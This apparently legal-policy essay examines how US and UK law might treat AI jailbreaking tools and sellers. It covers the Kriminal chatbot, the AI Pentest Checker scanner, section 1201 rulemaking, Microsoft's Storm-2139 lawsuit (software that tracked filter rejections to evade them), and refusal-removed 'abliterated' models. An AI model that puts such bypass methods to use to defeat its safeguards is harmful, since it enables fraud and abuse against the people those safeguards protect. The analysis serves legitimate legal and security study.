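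The meaning of "tailored" matters a great deal, and sources explain it differently. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) defines a tailored service as one without substantial lawful uses, while the Stanford summary describes one "primarily designed for infringement". If a court applied the idea to AI, a program mainly for jailbreaking that some safety teams also use would probably count as tailored under Stanford's definition but not under Jones Day's. Cotropia and Gibson also think the ruling leaves it unclear whether a hosting platform shows the necessary intent by ignoring a notice about specific content.

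The drug and copyright rules are more alike than they seem. Acty sold goods that her customers in general were likely to use with drugs, whereas Cox sold internet access, which has an almost endless range of lawful uses. Knowing that customers in general are likely to use a product unlawfully is much stronger evidence of a supplier's intent than knowing that a minority will.

British law has no comparable list of factors for judging a supplier's state of mind under section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. The Crown Prosecution Service covers the offence in its guidance for prosecutors, *Computer Misuse Act*. According to a lawyers' guide on Mondaq, a jury would look beyond the tool for evidence of what it was intended for. Much of that evidence would probably be the same kind that American courts consider.

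### Reading the signs in an AI tool

Advertising is the most direct evidence of a distributor's intent. The Supreme Court described a message designed to stimulate others to commit violations as the classic form of inducement. But the advertisement has to promote the forbidden use, as one offering convincing fake invoices promotes fraud. Advertising a chatbot as having "no filters" only promises that it won't refuse requests, which might also appeal to a crime novelist tired of mistaken refusals.

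The sales channel is weaker evidence, though it can narrow down what a seller is doing. Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats across online platforms, found that each one has its own role in the trade. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* gives its findings:

- People discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, an anonymous message board.
- They develop the methods together on Discord, a group chat service.
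- They sell on Telegram, a messaging service.
- They promote their work on X, often with links to Discord.

Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, said his view of X as a gateway was more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. In this view, an offer for sale on Telegram is more suspicious than a discussion on Discord. IT Brew warns that the line between criminal and merely unethical use is thin, and that breaking an AI company's rules can be legal.

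Platform bans also affect where people go. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit, X and GitHub had acted against jailbreaking, and that displaced users were filling Discord servers. A hobbyist may therefore be on Discord only because Reddit closed the group where she used to post.

A low price is weak evidence of intent, since it appeals to criminals and hobbyists alike. What the seller charges for can be stronger evidence. A seller who takes a share of each fraud has a much more direct stake in it than Grokster had in copying. Accepting cryptocurrency without an identity check protects criminal buyers, but it also suits people who value privacy.

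The audience matters most when the seller has chosen it. A service that advertises itself as a refuge for people banned by OpenAI or Anthropic is courting them much as StreamCast courted Napster's users. If criminals find a tool without the seller's encouragement, their use of it shows much less about the seller's intent, at least until the seller knows that they are most of its customers.

Instructions and support show what the seller expects customers to do. A manual for honest testers would normally explain how to get permission and report findings. Advising a customer on how to keep a victim from noticing goes well beyond ordinary technical support.

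Vetting and built-in limits are useful mainly as evidence of good intentions. A seller loses some sales by asking buyers for proof of employment, or by limiting the program to systems that users can show they control. A fraudster would have little reason to give up those sales, but could add a notice forbidding illegal use at no cost. The absence of vetting is only weak evidence of bad intent, because most software has none.

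A seller's response to a complaint is most informative about intent when the seller takes some action. A developer who learns that a customer is using her program for fraud may close the account. Another may move the program to a new address and tell customers where to find it. After *Cox*, simply carrying on as before is poor evidence of intent in an American copyright case, but helping customers to continue comes closer to inducement.

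### Two products from 2026

Kriminal is a paid chatbot that anyone can find through Google. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines its website, its advertising and the code the site sends to visitors' browsers. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, published the research on 19 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

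AI Pentest Checker began less openly. Maor (2026) traced it for the security company Cato Networks in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*. In March, someone calling himself Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum, greeted its members as "shadow colleagues" and posted a free guide to bypassing an AI model's safeguards. He claimed that his income depended on these methods, and said he was new and wanted to earn trust. On 21 June he came back with the product, an automated scanner that looks for weaknesses in websites and writes a report on them.

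| Kind of evidence | Kriminal | AI Pentest Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising words | "No filters, no guardrails" | Automated testing of websites for weaknesses |
| Sales channel | Public website; advertisement on a cybercrime network | Cybercrime forum |
| Price and payment | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month; cryptocurrency without identity checks | Free keys for the first 50 testers; Trim sought partners to make money from it |
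| Audience | The general public and members of the cybercrime network | Forum members |
| Instructions and support | Four ready-made personas for different tasks | Trim's earlier guide on the same forum |
| Vetting of buyers | No identity check at payment | None reported |
| Built-in limits | Monthly message allowances; no safety limits reported | None reported |
| Conduct after a complaint | None reported | None reported |

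The rest of Kriminal's site and its advertising are stronger evidence that its operators want to help criminals than its slogan, which would not prove this alone. The operators offer a persona for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) and "identity construction", and they promise a coding mode that will write attack code without restrictions. The name Kriminal is at least as suggestive as Swaptor, and the operators advertised on a cybercrime network.

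Some of ThreatDown's other inferences are less certain. It interprets a persona for "money flows" and "asset tracing" as help with money laundering, but forensic accountants and divorce lawyers trace assets too. Kriminal's operators claim on its home page that more than 2,300 active users have sent more than 18,400 messages, or about eight each. If that is accurate, most customers may only have tried it out, so it is hard to know what they generally use it for. The operators could also have made the numbers up.

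Kriminal's advertising is poor evidence of a bypass. Its operators told the cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of someone else's service. If that were true, it would have no safeguard to bypass, and a law against marketing bypass tools might not cover the advertisement. But ThreatDown found from the site's code that Kriminal mostly resells answers from xAI's Grok after bypassing Grok's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes this finding as well supported, because the code and the chatbot's answers agree, but the reported use of Anthropic's Claude as less certain. A case against Kriminal as a bypass tool would therefore need technical evidence as well as the advertising.

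The evidence is also spread among several companies. ThreatDown notes that Cloudflare, which carries the site's traffic, can't see what the traffic is for, and that the payment company can see a payment but not what it was for. Each company might reasonably find its own evidence too weak to act on, even if the combined evidence would be convincing.

AI Pentest Checker is a harder case because its description would suit an ordinary security product, and businesses pay for reports on the weaknesses of their own websites. Like Acty's scales, the scanner has honest uses, and the suspicion comes from where and how Trim offered it. He offered it on a cybercrime forum, after writing a guide in March that, by his own account, was meant to win the forum's trust. The guide also told readers where to buy black-market access to Claude for $4.

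The case against Trim has gaps. Maor describes the product as commercially deployed but reports no particular sale or victim. Trim also pointed readers to a public gallery of scans, and Maor does not say whether the owners of the scanned websites had agreed. The gallery was an ordinary demonstration if they had, but if they had not, Trim was publishing a list of weak targets, which would be stronger evidence of his intent than his choice of forum.

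Trim's greeting, his guide and his choice of forum also overlap as evidence. Someone who posts on a crime forum will naturally address criminals, so the greeting is weaker evidence of intent there than it would be elsewhere.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this overlap can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tools are made for abuse, and that sellers promise there are no limits on 64 per cent of the abusive tools and 8 per cent of the others. The promise is eight times as common among abusive tools, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the abusive tools and 10 per cent of the others are sold only for cryptocurrency, without an identity check. This sign has a likelihood ratio of 4.

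If an investigator sees only the promise, the tool could be any of 64 abusive tools or 72 honest ones. The probability that it is made for abuse has therefore risen from 10 to 47 per cent.

If a tool shows both signs, the probability of abuse depends on how the signs are related. If they are independent within each group, 40 per cent of the 64 abusive tools with the promise also have the payment method, or 25.6 tools on average. Among the 72 honest tools with the promise, 10 per cent do, or 7.2 on average. The probability of abuse is then 25.6 divided by 32.8, or 78 per cent. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 8 and then by 4 gives the same answer, as odds of 32 to 9.

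The signs may well overlap, though. An honest seller whose customers dislike censorship may also take cryptocurrency because those customers care about privacy. Suppose both signs appear together on 36 of the 100 abusive tools and 27 of the 900 honest ones. The combination is then 12 times as common among abusive tools, not 32 times, and the probability that a tool with both signs is abusive is 36 divided by 63, or 57 per cent. The second sign raises that probability by only ten percentage points.

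A figure of 57 per cent could narrowly meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", but neither figure is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The result also depends heavily on the share of tools assumed to be made for abuse. If that share were only 1 per cent, the same two signs would put the probability that a tool was made for abuse at 24 per cent if they were independent and 11 per cent if they overlapped. Abusive tools are presumably more common on a crime forum than on a general code-hosting site, so an investigator might assume a higher share for a tool found on the forum, but can't then count the forum again as a separate sign.

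### Loud researchers, quiet criminals and free code

Honest researchers sometimes advertise their work in alarming terms. Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) is a press release with a headline about a jailbreak that "Enables Easy Creation of Password-Stealing Malware". A criminal could sell a product with almost the same words. But Cato made the claim under its own name, was promoting a research report and makes its money by selling protection to businesses. A host that searched only for alarming language would treat Cato much like Trim, whom Cato later exposed.

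Criminals can also make their products look legitimate. The U.S. Department of Justice warns in a leaflet on drug paraphernalia that marijuana pipes often carry a misleading notice saying they are only for tobacco. It suggests also looking at the display, the accompanying materials and the type of business. ThreatDown found that the AI services Kriminal, WormGPT, DadGPT and Xanthorox similarly presented themselves as legitimate software platforms. Kriminal's site has a status dashboard and a list of updates, like a software startup's.

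A published list of factors makes this kind of disguise easier, because a careful seller can use it to find and change whatever looks bad. The public website is the easiest part to clean up. Private answers to customers and old forum posts are harder to control, so they may be better evidence, but a host that sees only the website will not have them.

Free release on a public code site leaves much less evidence of intent to examine. There is no price or payment, the author vets nobody, and anyone who finds the page can use the program. Grokster's software was free too, but the company earned money from advertising and courted a particular group of users. Someone who releases a free testing program may do neither. The remaining evidence is the program's description, its instructions and the author's replies to users. If the author tells a user who asks that the program is for testing one's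 own systems, and declines to help with anything else, that is some evidence of good intentions.

An author who posts the code with two neutral lines of description and never replies to anyone has given almost no evidence of intent. Either a busy student or a cautious criminal might do this. Under the rule in *Sony*, an American copyright court could not infer bad intent merely from the release of such a program if it had substantial lawful uses. The test in *Posters 'N' Things* depends on what customers in general are likely to do, but a download count doesn't show who the users are or what they want. A host with so little evidence can judge only what the program does, or leave it online until better evidence appears.

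## Whether anti-circumvention law covers AI safeguards

Section 1201 of the US copyright title bans tools designed mainly for circumvention, even if their makers want nobody to commit a crime. A tool's function may therefore be enough to make it illegal, and a host can observe that function by running the tool, even if it knows nothing about the author or users. An AI provider could find the section useful against jailbreaking programs whose authors never accepted its terms. But the section applies only to locks on copyrighted works, and a chatbot that refuses to write ransomware isn't obviously protecting one.

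### The lock and the work

Section 1201 bans both bypassing an access control and supplying tools for doing so, and the same two definitions apply to both bans. A technological measure "effectively controls access to a work" if it normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. To circumvent a measure means to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without that authority.

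The DVD scrambling that DeCSS undid fits these definitions well. The film is already on the disc, and a licensed player applies a key to make it watchable.

To bring an AI safeguard under the same law, a provider has to show four things, one of which is that there is a copyrighted work behind the safeguard. The best candidate is the provider's software, because copyright probably protects at least some of the many programs that display a commercial chatbot's interface, check requests and count usage. Whether copyright protects the model itself is unsettled.

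The safeguard must also control access to that work. A provider can argue that a blocked request never reaches the model, so the filter keeps the user out of part of the software. But users of an online chatbot never receive the software. They send text and get text back, and the filter only withholds an answer. The answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, and even then it may have no copyright, because US law requires a human author.

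The safeguard has to require some information or process before it gives the user access. The provider could argue that an acceptable wording is the required information. This stretches the definition, because a content filter accepts almost any input, while a password system accepts only one string of characters.

Finally, the user must have circumvented the safeguard. "Avoid" and "bypass" are broad words, and someone who disguises a request so that a classifier misclassifies it has avoided the classifier in the everyday sense. But nobody disabled the classifier, which processed the request and wrongly let it through. The argument for circumvention is stronger against an altered client program that removes a filter setting, though the provider would still have to prove the other three points.

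### The request for a research exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from the ban on the act of circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office. The Register's advice on AI research, in the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), is the most detailed official discussion of whether jailbreaking counts as circumvention.

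The original petitioner, Weiss, asked for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI models. Other supporters, including a group of academics and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, wanted it to cover more harms, such as synthetic sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers backed an exemption for good-faith research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, not limited to security or safety, in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of their meeting with the Office. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of such research.

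The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray copy protection, and a group representing creators. They argued that the exemption could extend to disc players and televisions that contain AI. They also said that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that the providers' terms of use were stopping the research.

The Register thought the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption. Her first reason was that section 1201 was not the researchers' obstacle, since a provider can close their accounts even if copyright law permits the research. One study the supporters cited left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated failed jailbreaks got accounts suspended. The image company Midjourney twice banned a man investigating whether its product copied films.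 He opened two more accounts and finished the work, and nothing in the record showed that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

Her second reason was that the researchers were probably not circumventing anything. The table gives her view of each kind of barrier.

| Barrier | Does it control access to a work? | Is getting past it circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Account log-in | Yes | Not by using valid credentials, even in breach of the terms |
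| Limit on the number of requests | No | Probably not, by the methods the researchers described |
| Filters, system prompts and trained refusals | No | Apparently not, by jailbreak prompts |
| Trained refusals in a model that the researcher retrains | Unlikely | Not separately decided |

On filters and refusals, the Register relied on the fact that a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through in normal use. She also thought the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests was poorly defined. In one small test in the record, a filtering system blocked 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests but also 2 to 5 per cent of helpful ones. In another, OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even though nobody was trying to evade them. Those systems date from 2023 or earlier, and providers have improved their filters since. But even a much more accurate filter would accept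 countless prompts, so better accuracy would not answer her main point.

She added that even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. This makes it hard to describe the refusals as a lock.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Office on these exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and request limits but not about all jailbreaks. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention if the provider had trained the model not to reveal it. This is the strongest example for coverage. A system prompt is an existing text, usually written by a person, so it is plausibly a copyrighted work, and the training is plausibly an access control. The result would be odd for a safety rule, since section 1201 would protect the company's instructions to its chatbot but not the chatbot's refusal to help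 with a weapon.

### A refusal that helped researchers, and others

The Librarian adopted all of the Register's recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

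The refusal was good for researchers in one respect, because the Register of Copyrights thought they probably weren't breaking the law even without an exemption. The Register warned that granting one might imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news" for the same reason.

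The reasoning also covers people acting in bad faith. A filter handles an extortionist's jailbreak prompt the same way as a researcher's, so if the researcher's prompt is not circumvention, the extortionist's isn't either. The ban on tools uses the same definitions as the ban on the act, so if the Register is right, a program that only sends jailbreak prompts is outside section 1201 even if its author sells it to criminals. Other laws may still apply to that sale.

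A court doesn't have to follow the Register. She was assessing the evidence for an exemption and called parts of the record thin. She also said her view of the account rules did not mean she approved of people who break them. A provider with better technical evidence could ask a judge to reach a different conclusion, and Microsoft went to court within two months.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

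In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft accused them of using stolen access keys and their own software to make forbidden images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from 27 February 2025, which gives only Microsoft's side.

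The complaint names Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. Microsoft accuses these four, and an unnamed person in Austria, of supplying the network's tools and infrastructure. The other defendants are seven unnamed users. Microsoft says four of them made harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent, and three got into its systems but did not appear to make anything its terms forbid. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois linked to the proxy software, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to sue again.

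An API key is a long random code that a customer's software sends with each request to prove it comes from a paying account. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using several customers' keys to generate prohibited content. Microsoft says the keys were stolen, some from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its complaint says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants got them all, while its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members of the network collected exposed credentials from public sources.

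The defendants' software had two parts. De3u, a program on the user's computer, provided a simple screen for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A proxy passed those requests to Azure and returned the results. Microsoft says the software let people with little skill use stolen keys without writing code.

Microsoft alleges that de3u was designed to do several things besides making requests:

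- It tried to stop Azure from rewriting a user's prompt, which Azure does by default to make image requests safer.
- It detected and reported when Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking the content policy.
- Together with the proxy, it changed where Azure delivered the results for a customer's key.

The system could also remove the hidden data that marked an image as coming from Azure and insert its own. Microsoft says the stolen access, the control over prompts and the reports of rejections together let the defendants work out how to get around its filters.

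Some of these features have innocent uses. An automated tester also records which prompts a model refuses, and an illustrator may want the model to follow her exact words. Removing information about an image's origin is harder to justify, and using stolen keys is harder still. The design evidence is therefore much stronger when a court considers the stolen keys along with the features.

The defendants distributed de3u through a public page on the text-sharing site Rentry, which gave visitors the code they needed, and a GitHub repository, which held the source code. Microsoft also says that the suppliers sold access to other people and gave them detailed instructions. Microsoft used the sites' addresses to argue that a Virginia court had jurisdiction over defendants abroad, because the companies that manage addresses ending in ".org" and ".net" are based in Reston, Virginia.

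### Seven claims and one set of stolen keys

Most of Microsoft's seven claims depend on the stolen keys. The table shows what would probably happen to each claim if the defendants had used the same software with accounts they had paid for.

| Claim | Main allegation | Likely effect of removing the stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorised access to Azure's computers, causing losses of more than $5,000 | Much weaker, since a customer has permission to enter |
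| Section 1201, act of circumvention | Getting past the key system and the content filters at least 2,500 times | Depends mostly on the filters |
| Section 1201, supply of tools | Supplying technology primarily designed to get past Microsoft's access controls | Depends mostly on the filters |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Distributing harmful images with Microsoft's mark in their hidden data | Little change |
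| Racketeering law | Running an enterprise based on wire fraud and fraud with access codes | Probably fails |
| Trespass to property | Burdening Microsoft's computers without permission | Much weaker |
| Interference with contracts | Draining funds from customers' accounts | Fails |

In each of its two claims under section 1201, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, as an alternative to its actual losses. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

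Microsoft makes two arguments under section 1201, one about the keys and one about the filters. The first is that the key system controls access to Azure's copyrighted software. Of the two, this argument more clearly involves an access control, since the U.S. Copyright Office regards log-in systems as a standard example of one. It is harder to show that the defendants circumvented it. According to the Copyright Office, most district courts have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. A California court said in 2023 that circumvention requires "some manipulation of the technological measure at hand". On that view, logging in with a stolen key is not circumvention.

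Microsoft alleges that the defendants' software "dynamically manipulated" the keys and other account details, imitated genuine requests and changed where the results went. If it can prove this, it will have shown that the defendants did more than type in someone else's password. A court would still have to decide whether the changes helped them get past the key system or only made the service easier to misuse once they were inside.

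The second argument is that the defendants circumvented the content filters to reach parts of Azure's software otherwise closed to them. Microsoft describes the filter software itself as a creative work, based on "nuanced artistic and safety considerations". But a user who triggers a filter has already made that software run, so getting around the filter gives no further access to it. The image-generating software is a better candidate for the protected work. However, anyone with a working key can use it to make a harmless picture, such as one of a horse, so the filter seems to control what people do with the software rather than whether they can reach it.

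Some of the case depends little on harmful content. Microsoft accuses the three users who apparently made nothing forbidden of unauthorised access and circumvention, along with the rest. If they never asked for a forbidden image, the claims against them most naturally rest on the keys. Yuen's position is closer to that of a toolmaker. Microsoft includes him in the claim about supplying tools but does not list him among those who accessed Azure. However, it also says that his version of the proxy was built for Google's service and that he had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. No defendant in the case is accused only of writing a jailbreak program.

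### The seizure and what followed

The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website it considered essential to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists Michael Nachmanoff as the judge and includes a 10 January 2025 report on the seizure order. The filings became public that day.

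We can learn little about section 1201 from these orders, because a court can grant an injunction if the plaintiff is likely to win on one claim, and Microsoft's unauthorised access claim was much easier to support than its copyright claims.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and set its members against each other. People on channels Microsoft was monitoring guessed who the defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received e-mails from suspected members who blamed others. One e-mail described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys.

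This is reasonable evidence that the lawsuit frightened people, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether misuse fell afterwards. According to its complaint, Microsoft ended the main period of abuse in September 2024 by cancelling and replacing the stolen keys. This did not require a court, and it would not work against a tool that relied only on prompts.

The court appears not to have entered a final judgment, either after a trial or by default, which it can do when defendants do not respond. When Microsoft named the four defendants, it said it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. A referral only asks the authorities to investigate, and they may not charge anyone. So far, the case shows that a provider can get a court's help against a service built on stolen accounts. It remains unsettled whether a jailbreaking tool that uses no stolen accounts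 breaks section 1201.

### The exceptions for research

If a court accepted Microsoft's argument about filters, researchers would need an exception. The permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing both depend partly on what the researcher does with the findings.

The exception for encryption research applies only if the researcher obtained the encrypted work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. She may publish her findings, but a court will consider whether she shared them in a way meant to advance knowledge of encryption or in a way that helps people infringe copyright or breach security. It will also consider her training and whether, and when, she told the copyright owner what she had found. The exception would rarely help someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, because a refusal or a content filter does not encrypt anything.

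The exception for security testing is a better fit, but it requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer, whereas the encryption exception requires only an effort to get permission. A court considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether she handled them in a way that does not help others break the law. If she reports a jailbreak privately to the provider that hired her, she easily meets both conditions. If she posts the working prompt the day she finds it, she may meet neither, even if she wanted to warn the public.

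Neither exception excuses a violation of other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The exceptions therefore don't protect a tester who uses a stolen key, however carefully she reports her findings.

The Librarian also granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research in an earlier round. It covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or systems whose owner or operator has given permission. In 2024, NTIA asked the Register to read this exemption as covering some AI research, arguing that a biased answer can be a security flaw. She declined, partly because the exemption would still exclude researchers who test a provider's system without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office also had "significant reservations" about authorising people to use other companies' servers against those companies' wishes, since running a large AI model costs money.

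### The next round

The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one, on medical device repair. The security research exemption should therefore continue if the Librarian agrees.

The Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but its overview of the proceeding does not specify whether any of them concerns AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. They can now cite Microsoft's lawsuit, in which a large provider claims that evading its content filters is circumvention.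 They had no such example in 2024. The lawsuit is still weak evidence that honest researchers are at risk, because Microsoft brought the claim against people it accuses of theft.

A new exemption would not cover the supply of bypass tools, because the Librarian can lift only the ban on the act of circumvention.

In 2024 the Register suggested that Congress might want to legislate on AI research. A law written for AI could avoid the need to identify a copyrighted work that each safeguard protects. Britain's offence on image generators avoids that need for one kind of tool, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that the generator had bypassed any safeguard.

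## Testing frameworks, prompt collections and models with refusals removed

While the law is unsettled, hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face make most of the decisions about particular bypass tools. They have to judge each tool, its description and its access terms. The purpose tests work well for some of the best-known tools but badly for others, particularly models altered to remove refusals.

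Almost all the AI tools below are designed to get past safeguards, so it is more useful to ask whether each is primarily for crime, the purpose the Budapest Convention forbids.

### Testing frameworks

Microsoft published PyRIT in February 2024 for security staff and engineers who look for risks in generative AI systems. NVIDIA publishes garak, which it calls a vulnerability scanner for language models. Promptfoo, from a start-up of the same name, is for developers who want to test an AI application before release and after each change. All three are free, and their licences (MIT for PyRIT and promptfoo, Apache 2.0 for garak) let anyone use, alter or resell the code for any purpose.

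These frameworks pass the marketing test easily. Their publishers release them under their own names, write documentation for testers and gain nothing from a user's crime. The design also suggests that they are meant for testing, because the programs record which safeguards failed and how often. Developers need that record to fix the failures and to check later that the fixes worked. It is of little use to an extortionist, who needs only one prompt that works.

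Usefulness is harder to establish because people can download the programs without saying what they intend to test. Microsoft and NVIDIA must also expect some users to run them against other companies' models without permission. Doing so breaks rules such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, but it is not necessarily a crime. Such use would matter under the British belief test only if the publisher believed that users were likely to commit computer misuse offences.

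### Benchmarks and public prompt collections

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. HarmBench, from the Center for AI Safety and academic colleagues, and JailbreakBench, from a group of university researchers, are 2024 benchmarks that contain lists of harmful requests. JailbreakBench also keeps a public archive of jailbreak prompts so that other researchers can repeat the attacks and check the results.

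The prompt archive could also help an attacker, but providers can train their models against published prompts, and prompts that no longer work are still useful for comparing old models with new ones. Scale AI's benchmark pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one, which is clearer evidence of an honest purpose. Researchers need the harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too often, and an attacker has no use for them.

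The pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator publishes L1B3RT4S, a free collection of jailbreak prompts on GitHub, arranged by the company whose models they target. PiunikaWeb calls Pliny a well-known figure in the jailbreaking scene. A companion collection, CL4R1T4S, contains system prompts from commercial AI products, and Pliny presents publishing them as a matter of transparency.

L1B3RT4S openly promotes bypassing safety measures. Its name suggests that a jailbreak frees the model, which is a political or playful message rather than an offer to help with fraud. It would therefore fail a marketing test that rules out promoting bypasses, but probably pass one that only rules out promoting crime.

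The audience includes testers. On a page headed *Red-team AI without provider-side refusals*, the company abliteration.ai lists "Pliny-style techniques" among the attacks that customers can rerun against each new release of their own systems. This is only sales material, but it suggests that companies want to know whether their defences can withstand these prompts.

A benchmark and a hobbyist's collection may contain exactly the same prompt. The benchmark also comes with a scoring method, an explanation and its creators' real names, and a hosting platform has little else to judge by. These additions make the intended use easier to see, but they don't prove it, since a pseudonymous hobbyist may be honest and a fraudster can copy the layout of a research project.

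### Programs that remove refusals

Heretic automates the removal of refusals from open-weight models. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Heretic's owner, who goes by p-e-w, created it in September 2025 under the AGPL-3.0 licence. This licence requires people who distribute altered versions to share their source code but doesn't restrict what anyone uses the program for.

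Heretic's developers describe it on the project's Hugging Face page as removing "censorship (aka 'safety alignment')", and they don't claim that it is mainly a testing tool. If the forbidden purpose were bypassing safeguards, Heretic would fail all four purpose tests, and its developers couldn't argue that this was only one function among thirty.

If the forbidden purpose is crime, the same description counts in the developers' favour, because objecting to censorship is lawful. The project's page is less reassuring in one respect, since a recent upload listed there has "CriminalComputing" in its name. A member may have meant this as a joke, but the project says it exists partly to publish and curate high-quality altered models, so it has more responsibility for their names than a site where anyone can post.

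The underlying research has been public since 2024. According to the law firm Akerman, Heretic automated the technique, so a user needs no specialist knowledge and can finish in minutes on consumer hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the work used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now requires a laptop costing about $400. Alice also found that Heretic had become more popular on GitHub since February.

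### The altered models themselves

Most people who want a model with its refusals removed can download one that somebody else has made instead of using Heretic. These models are usually called "abliterated", after the most popular method of making them. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods, according to research WXXI cites from NCITE, a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

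One model with refusals removed is huihui.ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, an altered copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The publisher calls it a crude proof of concept, warns that it comes with no default safety guarantees and disclaims all responsibility for the consequences of its use. Users must log in and review some conditions before they can download it. The login gives Hugging Face a record of accounts, but users don't have to show who they are or what they want the model for.

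A court can judge an altered model better by asking why anyone would choose it over the original than by counting its functions. Both models are free and can translate letters, summarise reports and write ordinary code, so the main reason to choose the altered copy is that the original refuses some requests. If the court counted functions, the usefulness test would give a strange result, because nearly everything the altered model can do is innocent and bypassing would appear to be a tiny part of its use.

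That still doesn't make crime the primary purpose, because plenty of people whose requests are refused are honest. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model with its refusals removed has shown no preference between them and fraudsters. A publisher who trained the model further on attack material, or advertised it for breaking into systems, would be aiming it at attackers.

### A refusal-removed model for rent

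Abliteration.ai sells access to altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser or a connection to the customer's own software. The company wants to support offensive cyber work, red teaming and AI agent testing, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. A co-founder identified as Devon said defenders who can model bad actors will be able to "move as fast as possible".

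Abliteration.ai gives testers two reasons to use its model. The first is that ordinary models often refuse to write the hostile prompts a red team needs, while its own model will write them in bulk. The second is that it keeps its model fixed so that rounds of testing remain comparable. Other providers keep adjusting their models, and if the model writing the prompts has changed since the last round, a rise in successful attacks might reflect different prompts rather than weaker defences.

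Both are real problems for testers. The further claim, that the service reveals what the model beneath an application would do without its safeguards, applies only to applications that run on the same open-weight model. The service can't show how an unrestricted Claude or GPT model would behave, because abliteration.ai doesn't have the weights of either.

The company addresses its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, to red teams, trust and safety staff, machine-learning researchers and government contractors. It also offers a layer through which a customer can impose its own rules on the model and audit what staff do with it, features that would be of little interest to an extortionist working alone.

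The page's search keywords suggest a wider audience. They include "no filter ai", "unfiltered ai chat" and "claude refused prompt alternative". The company is therefore trying to attract people whose requests other providers have refused, though many of those requests may not have been dangerous.

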